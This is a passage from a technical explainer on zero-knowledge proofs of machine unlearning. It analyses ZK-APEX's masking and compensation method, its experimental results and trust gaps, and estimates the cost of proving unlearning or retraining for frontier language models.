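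The lender looks for neurons that respond more strongly to the deleted data than to the retained data. It divides each neuron's average activation on the deleted data by its average activation on the retained data and selects the neurons with the highest ratios. It then sends the brokers a mask that identifies those neurons' weights, and each broker sets those weights to zero.

Zeroing weights also damages what the broker's model has learned from its own clients, so the broker adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. Maheri and colleagues took the formula from Optimal Brain Surgeon, a method from the 1990s for shrinking neural networks. For one zeroed weight $w_i$, the change to all the weights is

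$$\delta = -\frac{w_i}{[H^{-1}]_{ii}}\, H^{-1} e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is a vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The curvature matrix $H$ describes how quickly the loss on the broker's data rises as the weights move, separately or together. Its exact computation requires second derivatives, so the broker uses an approximation, the empirical Fisher matrix. For each pair of weights, this contains the product of their two gradients, averaged over the broker's records.

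Suppose the broker's model has the weights 2 and 3, and its four client records have the gradients (2, 2), (−2, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0). They average to zero, as they should once the model has finished training on these records. The matrix and its inverse are

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the mask lists the first weight, the formula gives $\delta = (-2, 2)$, and the new weights are 0 and 5. The estimated rise in the loss on the broker's data, $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, is 4. It would have been 8 if the broker had zeroed the first weight and left the second at 3.

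The formula is correct for one weight, but the printed algorithm applies it to every weight in the mask and adds up the changes. If the mask lists both weights, the second change is (1.5, −3), and the two changes sum to (−0.5, −1). The weights end up at 1.5 and 2, although both should be zero.

Maheri and colleagues presented the framework as a poster at the 2025 IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy and left measuring the proofs to future work. They tested the unlearning on a vision transformer, an image classifier with the same layer structure as a language model. The model was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and personalized on sketches of subjects other than birds, such as fish. They then deleted the class "birds". The mask covered 2% of the weights in the model's MLP layers, the fully connected layers between the attention layers.

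| | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 93.7% | 71.5% |
| Mask only | 60.5% | 69.4% |
| Mask and compensation | 59.5% | 70.9% |

Compensation restored 1.5 of the 2.1 percentage points lost on the personal data, but the model still recognized most of the birds. This was weak forgetting, because a model retrained without any pictures of birds would have had no examples of those labels and should have scored close to zero on them.

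### Three equations for the circuit

The successor, *ZK-APEX* (MLSys 2026), changes how the provider chooses the mask and solves for all the zeroed weights together.

The provider now scores individual weights. It estimates how much the loss on the deleted data would rise if it set weight $\theta_i$ to zero:

$$S_i = -g_i\,\theta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,c_i\,\theta_i^2,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of that loss and $c_i$ its curvature for this weight. For a weight of 2 with a gradient of −1 and a curvature of 1, the estimate is 2 + 2 = 4. The provider puts the weights with the highest scores into the mask and publishes it.

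Ideally, the scores would be computed from each device's personalized weights, but the provider doesn't have those weights and the device doesn't have the deleted data. The provider therefore computes a single mask for all devices from the original model. *ZK-APEX* shows that the resulting error is small if personalization has changed the weights only a little, as is usual with LoRA. Its main experiment fine-tuned all the weights, so the argument applies less clearly there.

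The device then looks for the change $\delta$ that does the least estimated damage to its own data:

$$\min_\delta\; \tfrac12\,\delta^\top C\,\delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta_i = -\theta_i \text{ for every weight } i \text{ in the mask.}$$

The matrix $C$ is the empirical Fisher matrix plus a small positive number $\rho$ on the diagonal, called damping. With $E$ as the matrix that picks out the masked positions and $\theta_p$ as the personalized weights, the solution is

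$$\delta = -C^{-1}E\,(E^\top C^{-1}E)^{-1}E^\top\theta_p.$$

With both weights of the example in the mask, this gives (−2, −3), and both become zero.

The circuit never evaluates this formula. The device supplies $\delta$ and a list of auxiliary numbers $\lambda$, one for each masked weight, and the circuit checks three equations:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\theta_u &= \theta_p + \delta && \text{(assembly)}\\
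E^\top\delta + E^\top\theta_p &= 0 && \text{(masking)}\\
C\,\delta + E\,\lambda &= 0 && \text{(optimality)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The first equation connects the old and new weights, $\theta_p$ and $\theta_u$, and the device has committed to both. The second forces the masked weights to zero. In the third, $C\delta$ gives the slope of the estimated damage in the direction of each weight. The slope must be zero for the weights the device can adjust, because otherwise a different adjustment would do less damage. It can take any value for the masked weights, where $\lambda$ cancels it.

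In the example with only the first weight masked and the damping left out, the broker claims $\delta = (-2, 2)$. The circuit computes

$$C\delta = \begin{pmatrix} 4\cdot(-2) + 2\cdot 2 \\ 2\cdot(-2) + 2\cdot 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -4 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and accepts with $\lambda = 4$. If the broker had left the second weight at 3, the result would have been (−8, −4). No choice of $\lambda$ can cancel the −4, so the circuit would have rejected the update.

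The matrix consists of separate blocks, so the device can prove the update one block at a time. For a block of 512 weights, solving the system of equations by elimination takes about 45 million multiplications, while checking a proposed solution by multiplying the matrix by it takes 262,144. The check needs no lookup tables because it contains no activation functions. And because the update is deterministic, the device can't choose batches to help it forge.

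Whole-number arithmetic complicates the third equation. Suppose the lower right entry of $C$ were 3 instead of 2. The second weight would then have to change by 4/3, which rounds to 341 at a scale of 256. The second row gives 2 × (−512) + 3 × 341 = −1, so even an honest broker would fail an exact check. An implementation therefore has to allow a small remainder, which the printed equations don't include. If the remainder has length at most $\tau$, the device can move its weights from the true solution by at most $\tau/\rho$, so the parties should agree on $\tau$ and $\rho$ together.

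### Accuracy and proving time

The main experiment used ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 86 million weights, again personalized on sketches. The provider deleted 33,600 images, or 2.6% of the training data, and masked 4% of the weights in the MLP layers. All proofs used Halo2, a general-purpose proof system, and ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory. SCRUB, one of the methods in the comparison, alternates between raising the loss on the deleted data and lowering it on the rest.

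| | Accuracy on deleted data | Accuracy on personal data | Proving time | Peak memory | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 89.5% | 81.0% | — | — | — | — |
| Mask only | 50.2% | 74.3% | 1.5 h | 0.5 GB | 391.4 MB | 9.3 min |
| Mask and compensation | 50.2% | 80.9% | 2.0 h | 0.7 GB | 401.5 MB | 10 min |
| Gradient ascent, one pass | 50.2% | 72.6% | 4.9 million h* | 245 GB | 58 TB* | 217 min* |
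| SCRUB, one pass | 53.3% | 79.6% | 9.7 million h* | 245 GB | 110 TB* | 433 min* |
| Retraining | 50.1% | 81.0% | 25 million h* | 245 GB | 298 TB* | 4.0 million min* |

*Extrapolated from measurements of small parts of the circuit.

The mask lowered accuracy on personal data by 6.7 percentage points, and compensation recovered 6.6 of them. The "99%" in the abstract of *ZK-APEX* is this recovered share, although it reads as if it were the model's accuracy.

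On the deleted data, the match with retraining is close, but the figures are hard to reconcile with a random choice of images. A retrained model has never seen the deleted images, so if they were chosen at random, it should classify them about as well as any other new images, which would mean getting half of them wrong. The original model had only slightly more training data, so it should also get about half of new images wrong, but it classified 89.5% of the later deleted images correctly. An attacker could then guess which images were in the training data by checking which ones the model classified correctly. This attack would score about 70%, where 50% is chance, but the attack that *ZK-APEX* ran on the original model scored 54%. The sample may have come from a few classes, so that retraining lost much of what the model needed to recognize them.

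The claim that the method is ten million times faster than verified retraining depends on extrapolated figures. The training circuits did not fit into memory, so the researchers split them into parts, measured those, and multiplied by the number of parts and training images. For gradient ascent, the result is about 146 hours per image. At that rate, one pass over the 1.25 million remaining images would take 180 million hours, so the 25 million hours reported for retraining would not cover even one pass. The verification times don't scale consistently either, since retraining has five times as much proof data as gradient ascent but takes 18,000 times as long to verify.

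A specialized proof system would also narrow the gap. Kaizen took 56 seconds per image for a network whose forward pass needs roughly a hundredth as many multiplications as ViT-B/16. If its proving time grew in proportion, one pass of gradient ascent over the deleted images would take about 60,000 hours (seven years) to prove instead of 4.9 million hours. Masking would still be faster to prove, but the factor would fall to the tens of thousands.

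The two hours for the masked update were measured. The mask alone took three quarters of that time. Its calculation is trivial but still requires a proof about two committed sets of weights. The optimality check added only half an hour, which is surprisingly little given how large the curvature matrix could be. With full blocks of 256 for the roughly 57 million weights in the MLP layers, the matrix would have 14.5 billion entries and take up 58 GB at 32 bits each. Either the matrix in the experiment was much sparser, or most of the proving time depends little on the number of multiplications.

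The researchers also generated proofs on an iPhone 14 Pro Max. Proving one of the model's 12 transformer blocks apparently took 1.12 hours with curvature blocks of 256, so the whole model would take about 13 hours. Peak memory use was about 96 MB, which fits easily in a phone's memory.

Proof size and verification time may cause more trouble. The proof is about 400 MB, larger than the model itself, which is about 345 MB at 32 bits per weight. It protects the device's privacy but lacks the succinctness that makes SNARKs attractive. At ten minutes per proof, a lender with 1,000 brokers would need about a week to verify all their proofs on one machine. *ZK-APEX* proposes collecting deletion requests over a period and publishing one mask for all of them, so that each device makes a single proof per period. Recursion could shorten the proofs but would require more computation to produce them.

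*ZK-APEX* also tested the unlearning method on OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on code in Scala, C, C++ and Java, then personalized it on Rust and deleted a small part of the Scala data. Accuracy on the deleted code fell from 65.3% to 61.8%, compared with 61.5% after retraining. Accuracy on Rust fell from 77.4% to 71.6% with the mask alone. Compensation raised it to 75.6%, recovering about 70% of the loss. The researchers measured proving times only for the image classifier, not for this model.

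### What the proof takes on trust

The circuit treats the mask as a public input and doesn't check where it came from. The lender could publish an empty mask or pick weights at random, and every broker could still produce a valid proof. This isn't a problem for the lender, which chose the mask and only wants to know whether the brokers applied it. But the former customer can't tell from the proof whether the mask has anything to do with her record.

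The lender could in principle prove that it computed the scores correctly, but this would require proving a backward pass for every deleted record, which is most of the work in proving one pass of gradient ascent. It would be easier for an auditor to recompute the mask, since the lender holds both the original model and the deleted data.

The curvature matrix is a more serious weakness because it comes from the broker, the party the proof is supposed to keep honest. The broker commits to the matrix, and the circuit checks that the compensation is optimal for it. However, the circuit doesn't check that the matrix describes the broker's data or that it is positive definite, meaning that every change to the weights has a positive estimated penalty. *ZK-APEX* assumes this property, which guarantees that only one $\delta$ satisfies the equations.

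Suppose the broker commits to a matrix of zeros. Then $C\delta$ is zero for every $\delta$, and the optimality equation holds with $\lambda = 0$. The broker still has to zero the masked weights, but it can set the others to any values. If it had a copy of the deleted data, it could even train them on that data and prove that the result was the prescribed update.

To rule this out, the broker could supply the list of gradients behind the Fisher matrix, and the circuit could build the matrix from them and add the damping itself. The result would always be positive definite, but the broker could still invent the gradients. In the two-weight example, the matrix

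$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 26 & 5 \\ 5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

is positive definite and makes $\delta = (-2, 10)$ optimal, so the second weight would become 13 instead of 5. To design such a matrix for a particular outcome, the broker has to know the mask. The protocol therefore gains some protection by having the broker commit to the matrix before the lender sends the mask. The broker will need a new matrix whenever it trains its model further, though, and the lender would have to insist on receiving that commitment before publishing the next mask.

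Proving that the gradients came from real client files would require backward passes inside the circuit. This would take much less work than proving full training, because *ZK-APEX* estimates the matrix from about 1,000 records, but it would reintroduce the kind of computation the method is meant to avoid.

The proof also relies on an earlier commitment to the broker's starting model. Without a proof of where that model's weights came from, the broker could apply the mask to the lender's original model, prove that it had done so, and keep using its personalized model. *ZK-APEX* assumes that a proof of training or personalization has already established the commitment, and the two hours of proving don't include that earlier proof.

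Even if the starting model is valid, the broker may keep a copy of the old weights. The researchers leave secure erasure out of scope and aim for what they call verifiable use, which means that after the update, every output or further update must refer to the new commitment. The lender can enforce this only where it sees the outputs and requires proofs for them.

The choice of proof system can add another assumption, that of a trusted setup. *ZK-APEX* describes Halo2's polynomial commitments as free of a trusted setup but gives KZG, which needs one, as an example. The original Halo2 uses a different scheme that needs no trusted setup, while some later versions use KZG. If the implementation used KZG, the lender would have to make sure that no broker had kept the trapdoor from the setup.

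### Correct procedure and actual forgetting

*ZK-APEX* claims to prove only that the device followed the procedure. It states that "semantic forgetting is not a cryptographic guarantee" and uses experiments to assess how much influence the deleted data still has.

The two-weight example shows how compensation could undermine forgetting. The update changes the weights from 2 and 3 to 0 and 5, so any prediction that depends only on their sum stays the same. If the deleted record had influenced the model through that sum, the broker would have zeroed the correct weight and then moved the record's influence to the neighbouring one. Compensation is meant to preserve the model's behaviour on the personal data, whether or not the deleted data shaped that behaviour.

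To address this, *ZK-APEX* derives a limit on how much of the forgetting any compensation can undo. Ignoring higher-order terms, compensation can reduce the rise in the loss on the deleted data by at most

$$\frac{\big(\lVert g_{\text{rest}}\rVert + \lVert H_{\text{rest,mask}}\rVert\,\lVert\theta_{\text{mask}}\rVert\big)^2}{2\,\mu_{\min}}.$$

Here $g_{\text{rest}}$ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the unmasked weights, $H_{\text{rest,mask}}$ measures how strongly masked and unmasked weights interact, and $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest curvature among the unmasked weights after damping. The limit is low if the mask includes nearly all the weights that matter for the deleted data and those weights interact little with the rest. But calculating the limit requires both the deleted data, which only the lender has, and the personalized weights, which only the broker has, so neither can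 check alone whether it is low in a particular case.

In tests, results stayed close to those of retraining when the provider deleted up to 10% of the training data, but forgetting was noticeably weaker at 20%. The mask still covered 4% of the weights, which was probably too few for so large a deletion.

When the deleted images all came from a single class, the model's accuracy on them again matched that of a retrained model. But the researchers removed only 600 images, about half of a typical ImageNet class, so the model could still learn the class from the rest. These tests don't show whether the method could remove a whole class, which the earlier framework had failed to do with birds.

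Matching a retrained model's accuracy also doesn't show that the information is gone from the weights. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Roots Beneath the Cut* that zeroing weights in image-generating diffusion models can leave recoverable traces of what was erased.

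## The distance to frontier language models

Suppose the former customer once described her debts on a web forum, and an AI company trained a large language model on the post. She asks the company to delete it. The company could run a short unlearning fine-tune or retrain the model without the post, and she would want proof that it had done so. Nobody has produced such a proof for a frontier model. The largest model in a measured proof of unlearning is the image classifier in *ZK-APEX*, with 86 million weights, while frontier language models have hundreds of billions or more.

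One can still use the timings of other proofs to estimate how long such a proof would take. The estimates that follow are rough, and none of the researchers cited has published or tested them.

### Proofs of inference as a floor

A proof of a training step contains everything in a proof of inference, so proving a training step takes at least as long as proving inference with the same technique.

This floor has dropped quickly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that in 2024 the compiler ZKML took about an hour to prove one inference with an 81-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In the same year, zkLLM used a GPU to prove inference with a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. A year later, Qu, Sun and colleagues presented *zkGPT*, which proves GPT-2 inference in about 22 seconds on a CPU.

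Two systems from November 2026 go much further. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and prove that a response came from it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented a prover for models with public weights and compared it with FlashProve. The overhead for FlashProve in the table comes from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

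| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | Qwen2.5-32B, all parameters used for each token |
| Hardware | One H100 GPU | One RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPU |
| Speed | About 111 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 s, or about 44 per second |
| Proving time relative to plain inference | 70–95 times | 41–50 times |
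| Longest text measured | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proof hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Proof size | About 18.8 MB | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Part of the reply checked | By default, one token | All of it, including random sampling |

Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, a six- to eightfold improvement per year over about two years. Sable is not zero-knowledge, but this probably doesn't explain the speedup, since FlashProve hides the weights and takes about as long per active parameter and token. Newer GPUs explain some of the speedup, but they also make training faster, so the overhead of a proof relative to the computation has fallen by less.

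The trend is too short to forecast from, and not every recent result fits it. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens took 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large on 32 CPU threads. Much of this time was fixed overhead, since proving 32 tokens took only about 1.8 times as long as proving 4.

### A short unlearning fine-tune

Take a model with 13 billion parameters and an unlearning fine-tune of 1,000 steps, with 16 texts in each. Liao and colleagues needed 249 seconds to prove a LoRA step on one text for OPT 13B, plus 554 seconds for commitments. If every text takes that long and batching saves nothing, the total on one A100 GPU is

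$$1{,}000 \times 16 \times (249 + 554)\text{ s} \approx 12.8\text{ million s} \approx 149\text{ days}.$$

If the commitments cover the frozen weights, as their size suggests, the company makes them only once and the total falls to 46 days.

The company can finish sooner by running the fine-tune first, saving the LoRA matrices after each step, and then proving the steps in parallel on more machines. With 149 GPUs it would finish in about a day. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, roughly the price on which Solberg's cost figures are based, the proofs would cost between $3,000 and $9,000. Checking them would take almost 17 hours, unless recursion combined them into a single proof.

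A single forum post might need far fewer steps. Jang and colleagues found that a few updates could make a language model stop reproducing a text. Proving ten updates on one post would take between 50 minutes and a little over two hours, so proving time is not a major barrier to this kind of unlearning for a 13-billion-parameter model. The company would still need to fill the gaps in the published zkLoRA protocol, and the customer would have to accept an approximate method.

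These figures depend heavily on LoRA. If the company updated all 13 billion weights with AdamW, it would have to commit to the new weights and both running averages after every step. Over 1,000 steps, these commitments would add 19 days on one GPU at the commitment speed that Liao and colleagues measured, or up to 64 days at the slower speed that Liang and colleagues measured for zkLLMPoT.

### Retraining from scratch

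Now suppose the company retrains the model on 2 trillion tokens without the post. To apply the 249 seconds to this run, one needs to know how many tokens the proof covered, and Liao and colleagues do not give the length of their text. Liang and colleagues offer a clue. They estimate that proving only the forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens takes 131 seconds, also on an A100. A proof that includes the backward pass and takes less than twice as long probably covers a text of a few hundred tokens. Assuming 2,048 tokens instead favours the proof, and gives

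$$\frac{2\times 10^{12}}{2{,}048}\times 249\text{ s} \approx 2.4\times 10^{11}\text{ s} \approx 68\text{ million GPU-hours}.$$

With 512 tokens, the result is four times as high.

A more optimistic estimate scales Solberg's inference timing of 92.5 seconds down in proportion to the number of parameters. It assumes that a full training step takes three times as long to prove as a forward pass, because the backward pass has twice as many matrix products. Nobody has built a proof of training that runs at this speed.

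For comparison, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter and token, or $1.56\times 10^{23}$ for the whole run. An A100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 350,000 hours.

| Basis of the estimate | GPU-hours to prove the run | Relative to training | H100s needed to keep pace with Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLoRA, 512 tokens per text | 270 million | 780 times | 13 million |
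| zkLoRA, 2,048 tokens per text | 68 million | 195 times | 3.2 million |
| Three times Sable's inference time | 15 million | 44 times | 720,000 |

At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the company would pay between $38 million and $675 million to prove a run that costs less than $1 million. It would pay this again every time it retrained, although one run can cover all the deletion requests received since the previous one.

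The final column scales the estimates up to Llama 3.1 405B. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Meta trained this model with about $3.8\times 10^{25}$ operations on 16,384 H100s, roughly 240 times the computation of the 13-billion-parameter run. If the overhead stayed the same, Meta would have needed between 720,000 and 13 million H100s to produce the proof in the time training took. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the largest models since then have needed more computation.

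The overhead may be lower for larger models. When Liang and colleagues compared models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, the number of parameters rose 104-fold but proving time rose only 8.3-fold, because much of the work depends on intermediate values. If this trend continued up to 405 billion parameters, the two zkLoRA-based estimates for Llama would fall by a factor of six or seven. Longer training texts would raise them, because of attention.

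Even the highest of these estimates is far below the overhead of about 500,000 that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite from an earlier analysis of AI governance.

Several assumptions make the estimates of proving time too low. zkLoRA's timings probably leave out normalization and the loss, and the estimates include nothing for recursion, failed machines, or moving data between machines. Using LoRA timings for full training has a fairly small effect. With batches of 4 million tokens, the run has 500,000 steps. Committing to all the weights and running averages after every step would take 0.2 to 0.8 million GPU-hours in total, at most about 1% of the middle estimate. The company would also have to prove a gradient for every weight matrix, but matrix products account for a small part of proving time. In Liang and colleagues' measurements, products with the weights took 4 to 6 of the 41 to 59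 seconds.

### Proving a random sample of steps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to avoid most of this work by proving only a sample of the steps. Before training, the company commits to its data, its initial weights and a description of the architecture. At every step it publishes hashes of selected intermediate values, while devices on the network record what the machines send each other. An auditor then picks the sample at random, and the company has to prove that the committed procedure produced the recorded values.

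They estimate that this would add between 2% and 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, mainly because the machines would have to run deterministically. The estimate excludes generating the proofs for the chosen steps. They have not built the system and expect a usable proof of concept to take about three years.

Sampling works well for a claim such as a limit on total computation, which a company could break only by misreporting many steps, but it works badly for a deletion. The forum post might have appeared in a single batch out of 500,000. If the company secretly trained on it again in one step, an auditor who checked 1,000 random steps would have a 0.2% chance of catching it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check 95% of the steps, which is nearly as much work as checking them all.

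### Obstacles besides time

Frontier developers train in low-precision floating point, often in a 16-bit format called BF16. A BF16 number has only two or three significant digits but can be extremely large or small, which suits gradients that differ by many orders of magnitude. Fixed-point numbers are evenly spaced, so the smallest gradients can round to zero. For inference, Solberg works around this by varying the scale from row to row. The resulting whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B gives the same most likely token as the BF16 model 86.3% of the time, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, is 8.3% higher. Whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models came within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. None of the systems discussed so far has trained a large language model from scratch in this kind of arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues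 want to check BF16 operations directly, but they have not implemented this part of their design either.

To make floating-point training repeatable, the company also has to fix the order in which thousands of processors add up their numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that forcing a fixed order slowed a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. Fixing the order is harder when several GPUs share the work of a single layer. The deterministic settings for that case cut the rate at which GPUs exchange data by 64% to 89%, and the researchers propose new software to avoid this slowdown. Whole-number training doesn't need a fixed order, because whole numbers give the same sum in any order as long as the machines round only after adding everything up.

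The size of the computation can also break a proof system that is safe for small models. Sable uses a field with about 2.1 billion elements because arithmetic in a small field is fast. In the lookup argument described earlier, each value $s$ that the prover looks up adds a term $1/(\beta+s)$ to a sum. If a dishonest prover includes the same false value exactly $p$ times, where $p$ is the size of the field, those terms add up to

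$$\frac{p}{\beta+s} = 0,$$

and the false values disappear from the check. A small model never makes 2.1 billion lookups, but a 16,384-token text in Qwen2.5-32B requires about 700 billion. Solberg therefore splits them into groups that are smaller than the field. Systems with 255-bit fields, such as zkLoRA, don't need this precaution, but each of their arithmetic operations takes longer.

Adaptive optimizers look manageable by comparison. The optimizer runs once per step, however many tokens the batch contains, so its share of the work is small when batches are large. Among the designs for language models covered so far, only that of Akgül and colleagues includes AdamW in the proof, and their timings are doubtful.

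Many frontier models are mixtures of experts, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. FlashProve and Sable can both prove inference for such models, and *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a prover that checks a sample of the matrix products and never reads the experts that a text did not use. Sable gains less from unused experts. It needed 84.7 seconds for a mixture that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, compared with 121.8 seconds for a related model that uses all 32 billion. In training, a batch of millions of tokens will normally use every expert, so the prover would have to read them all. It would also have to prove the gradients that adjust the router. No published system does this, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave mixtures of experts to later work.

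Committing to trillions of tokens would take little of the total time. At 4 bytes each, 2 trillion tokens fill 8 terabytes. The standard hash function BLAKE3 processes 64 bytes at a time, and Solberg reports that the main part of a proof for one such operation takes 2.8 microseconds. At that rate, proving the hashes of all the data would take about 100 GPU-hours, and the Merkle paths for texts of 2,048 tokens would add another 23. Even if the complete proof took ten times as long, that would be very little compared with millions of GPU-hours.

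Finding every copy of the post in those 8 terabytes may be harder. Other sites may have copied it, people may have quoted it in replies, and an archive may have saved it with different spacing. Each version has its own hash, so a proof that the dataset doesn't contain the original doesn't show that the others are gone. Web text also has no index like the account numbers a lender uses to look up customers.

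After pretraining, the main training run, developers fine-tune a model on examples of good answers and then train it further with reinforcement learning. Akgül and colleagues outline how their proof could cover training on pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own training texts, so a proof would have to show that they were generated with the committed weights and fair random choices. Sable can prove this for a single reply, because it derives the random choices from a seed that the prover can't pick. The proof would also have to cover the scores given to the texts, which may come from another model, from people, or from running a program that the model generated. No measured system proves reinforcement learning for a language model. A company that retrained without the forum post would have to repeat all these stages, because the old fine-tuning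 updates were made for different weights.

### Proving a test result instead

Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of proving training by not proving it. Their system, zkLLMPoT, produces an outcome proof, which shows how well a committed model predicts certain texts. The name stands for zero-knowledge proof of training, but the circuit contains no training step. The protocol works like this:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure and which results would be acceptable.
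2. The company fixes the circuit and commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the company.
4. The company runs the model on them and proves the result.

Because the company commits before it sees the texts, it can't tune the model to them. The usual measure is the training loss, $-\log p$ for each correct token, summed over the text. The auditor can leave out some tokens, such as those in a prompt.

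For texts of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion. Verification takes less than half a second. The company must also commit to the weights, which takes another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model. It can reuse this commitment in later audits. The researchers calculated all these times by adding up separate benchmarks of the main operations, which they ran on made-up numbers in matrices of the right size. For some operations in the larger models, they interpolated between measurements. They have not reported the time for a complete proof about a real model.

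The time doesn't depend on how long the company trained the model. Liang and colleagues therefore call zkLLMPoT more efficient than earlier proofs of training, such as Kaizen. The comparison is misleading because a Kaizen proof shows a customer how the weights were produced, while a zkLLMPoT proof shows only how they perform.

The former customer could still learn something about her post from an outcome proof. Liang and colleagues suggest using the loss on a single text as a sign of memorization. Suppose the model's average loss per token on the post was 0.4 before the deletion, which means a typical probability of 67% for each correct token. The model could then probably recite long passages. If the loss on the new committed weights is 3.0, the typical probability is 5%. The auditor could also request proofs for similar posts written after the company collected its data. If their average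 loss is 3.1, the model predicts the deleted post about as badly as posts it has never seen. Jang and colleagues used a similar test for forgetting. At 131 seconds per text, a comparison with 1,000 other posts would take about 36 hours on one GPU.

This is evidence that the model no longer recites the post, but it isn't a proof of unlearning. The company could leave the post in its training data and add a few updates that raise the loss on that exact wording. The model might then still answer correctly when asked how much the customer owed. Conversely, the loss may be low even though the company removed the post and retrained the model from scratch, if the post consists mostly of stock phrases or a newspaper quoted it.

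Having the company commit to its weights before the test gives little protection in this case. It works when the company can't guess the test texts, but here the customer named the post in her request, so the company can prepare the weights for the test before committing to them. The auditor could make this harder by writing paraphrases and questions about the post after the commitment. It would then be difficult to say what loss is acceptable on them, since nobody knows how a model that had never seen the post would score. Liang and colleagues note that each new kind of test needs its own reference texts to establish an acceptable range. They cite studies in which training on a whole field, such as biomedicine, changed the average loss by about 0.3. The losses on two forum posts can easily differ by more than that, even if the model has seen neither.

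The test texts are also public inputs to the proof, so anyone who verifies the result has to read the post the customer wanted removed. In the hash-list design, the lender publishes only hashes. Having one trusted auditor do the checking could limit this exposure.
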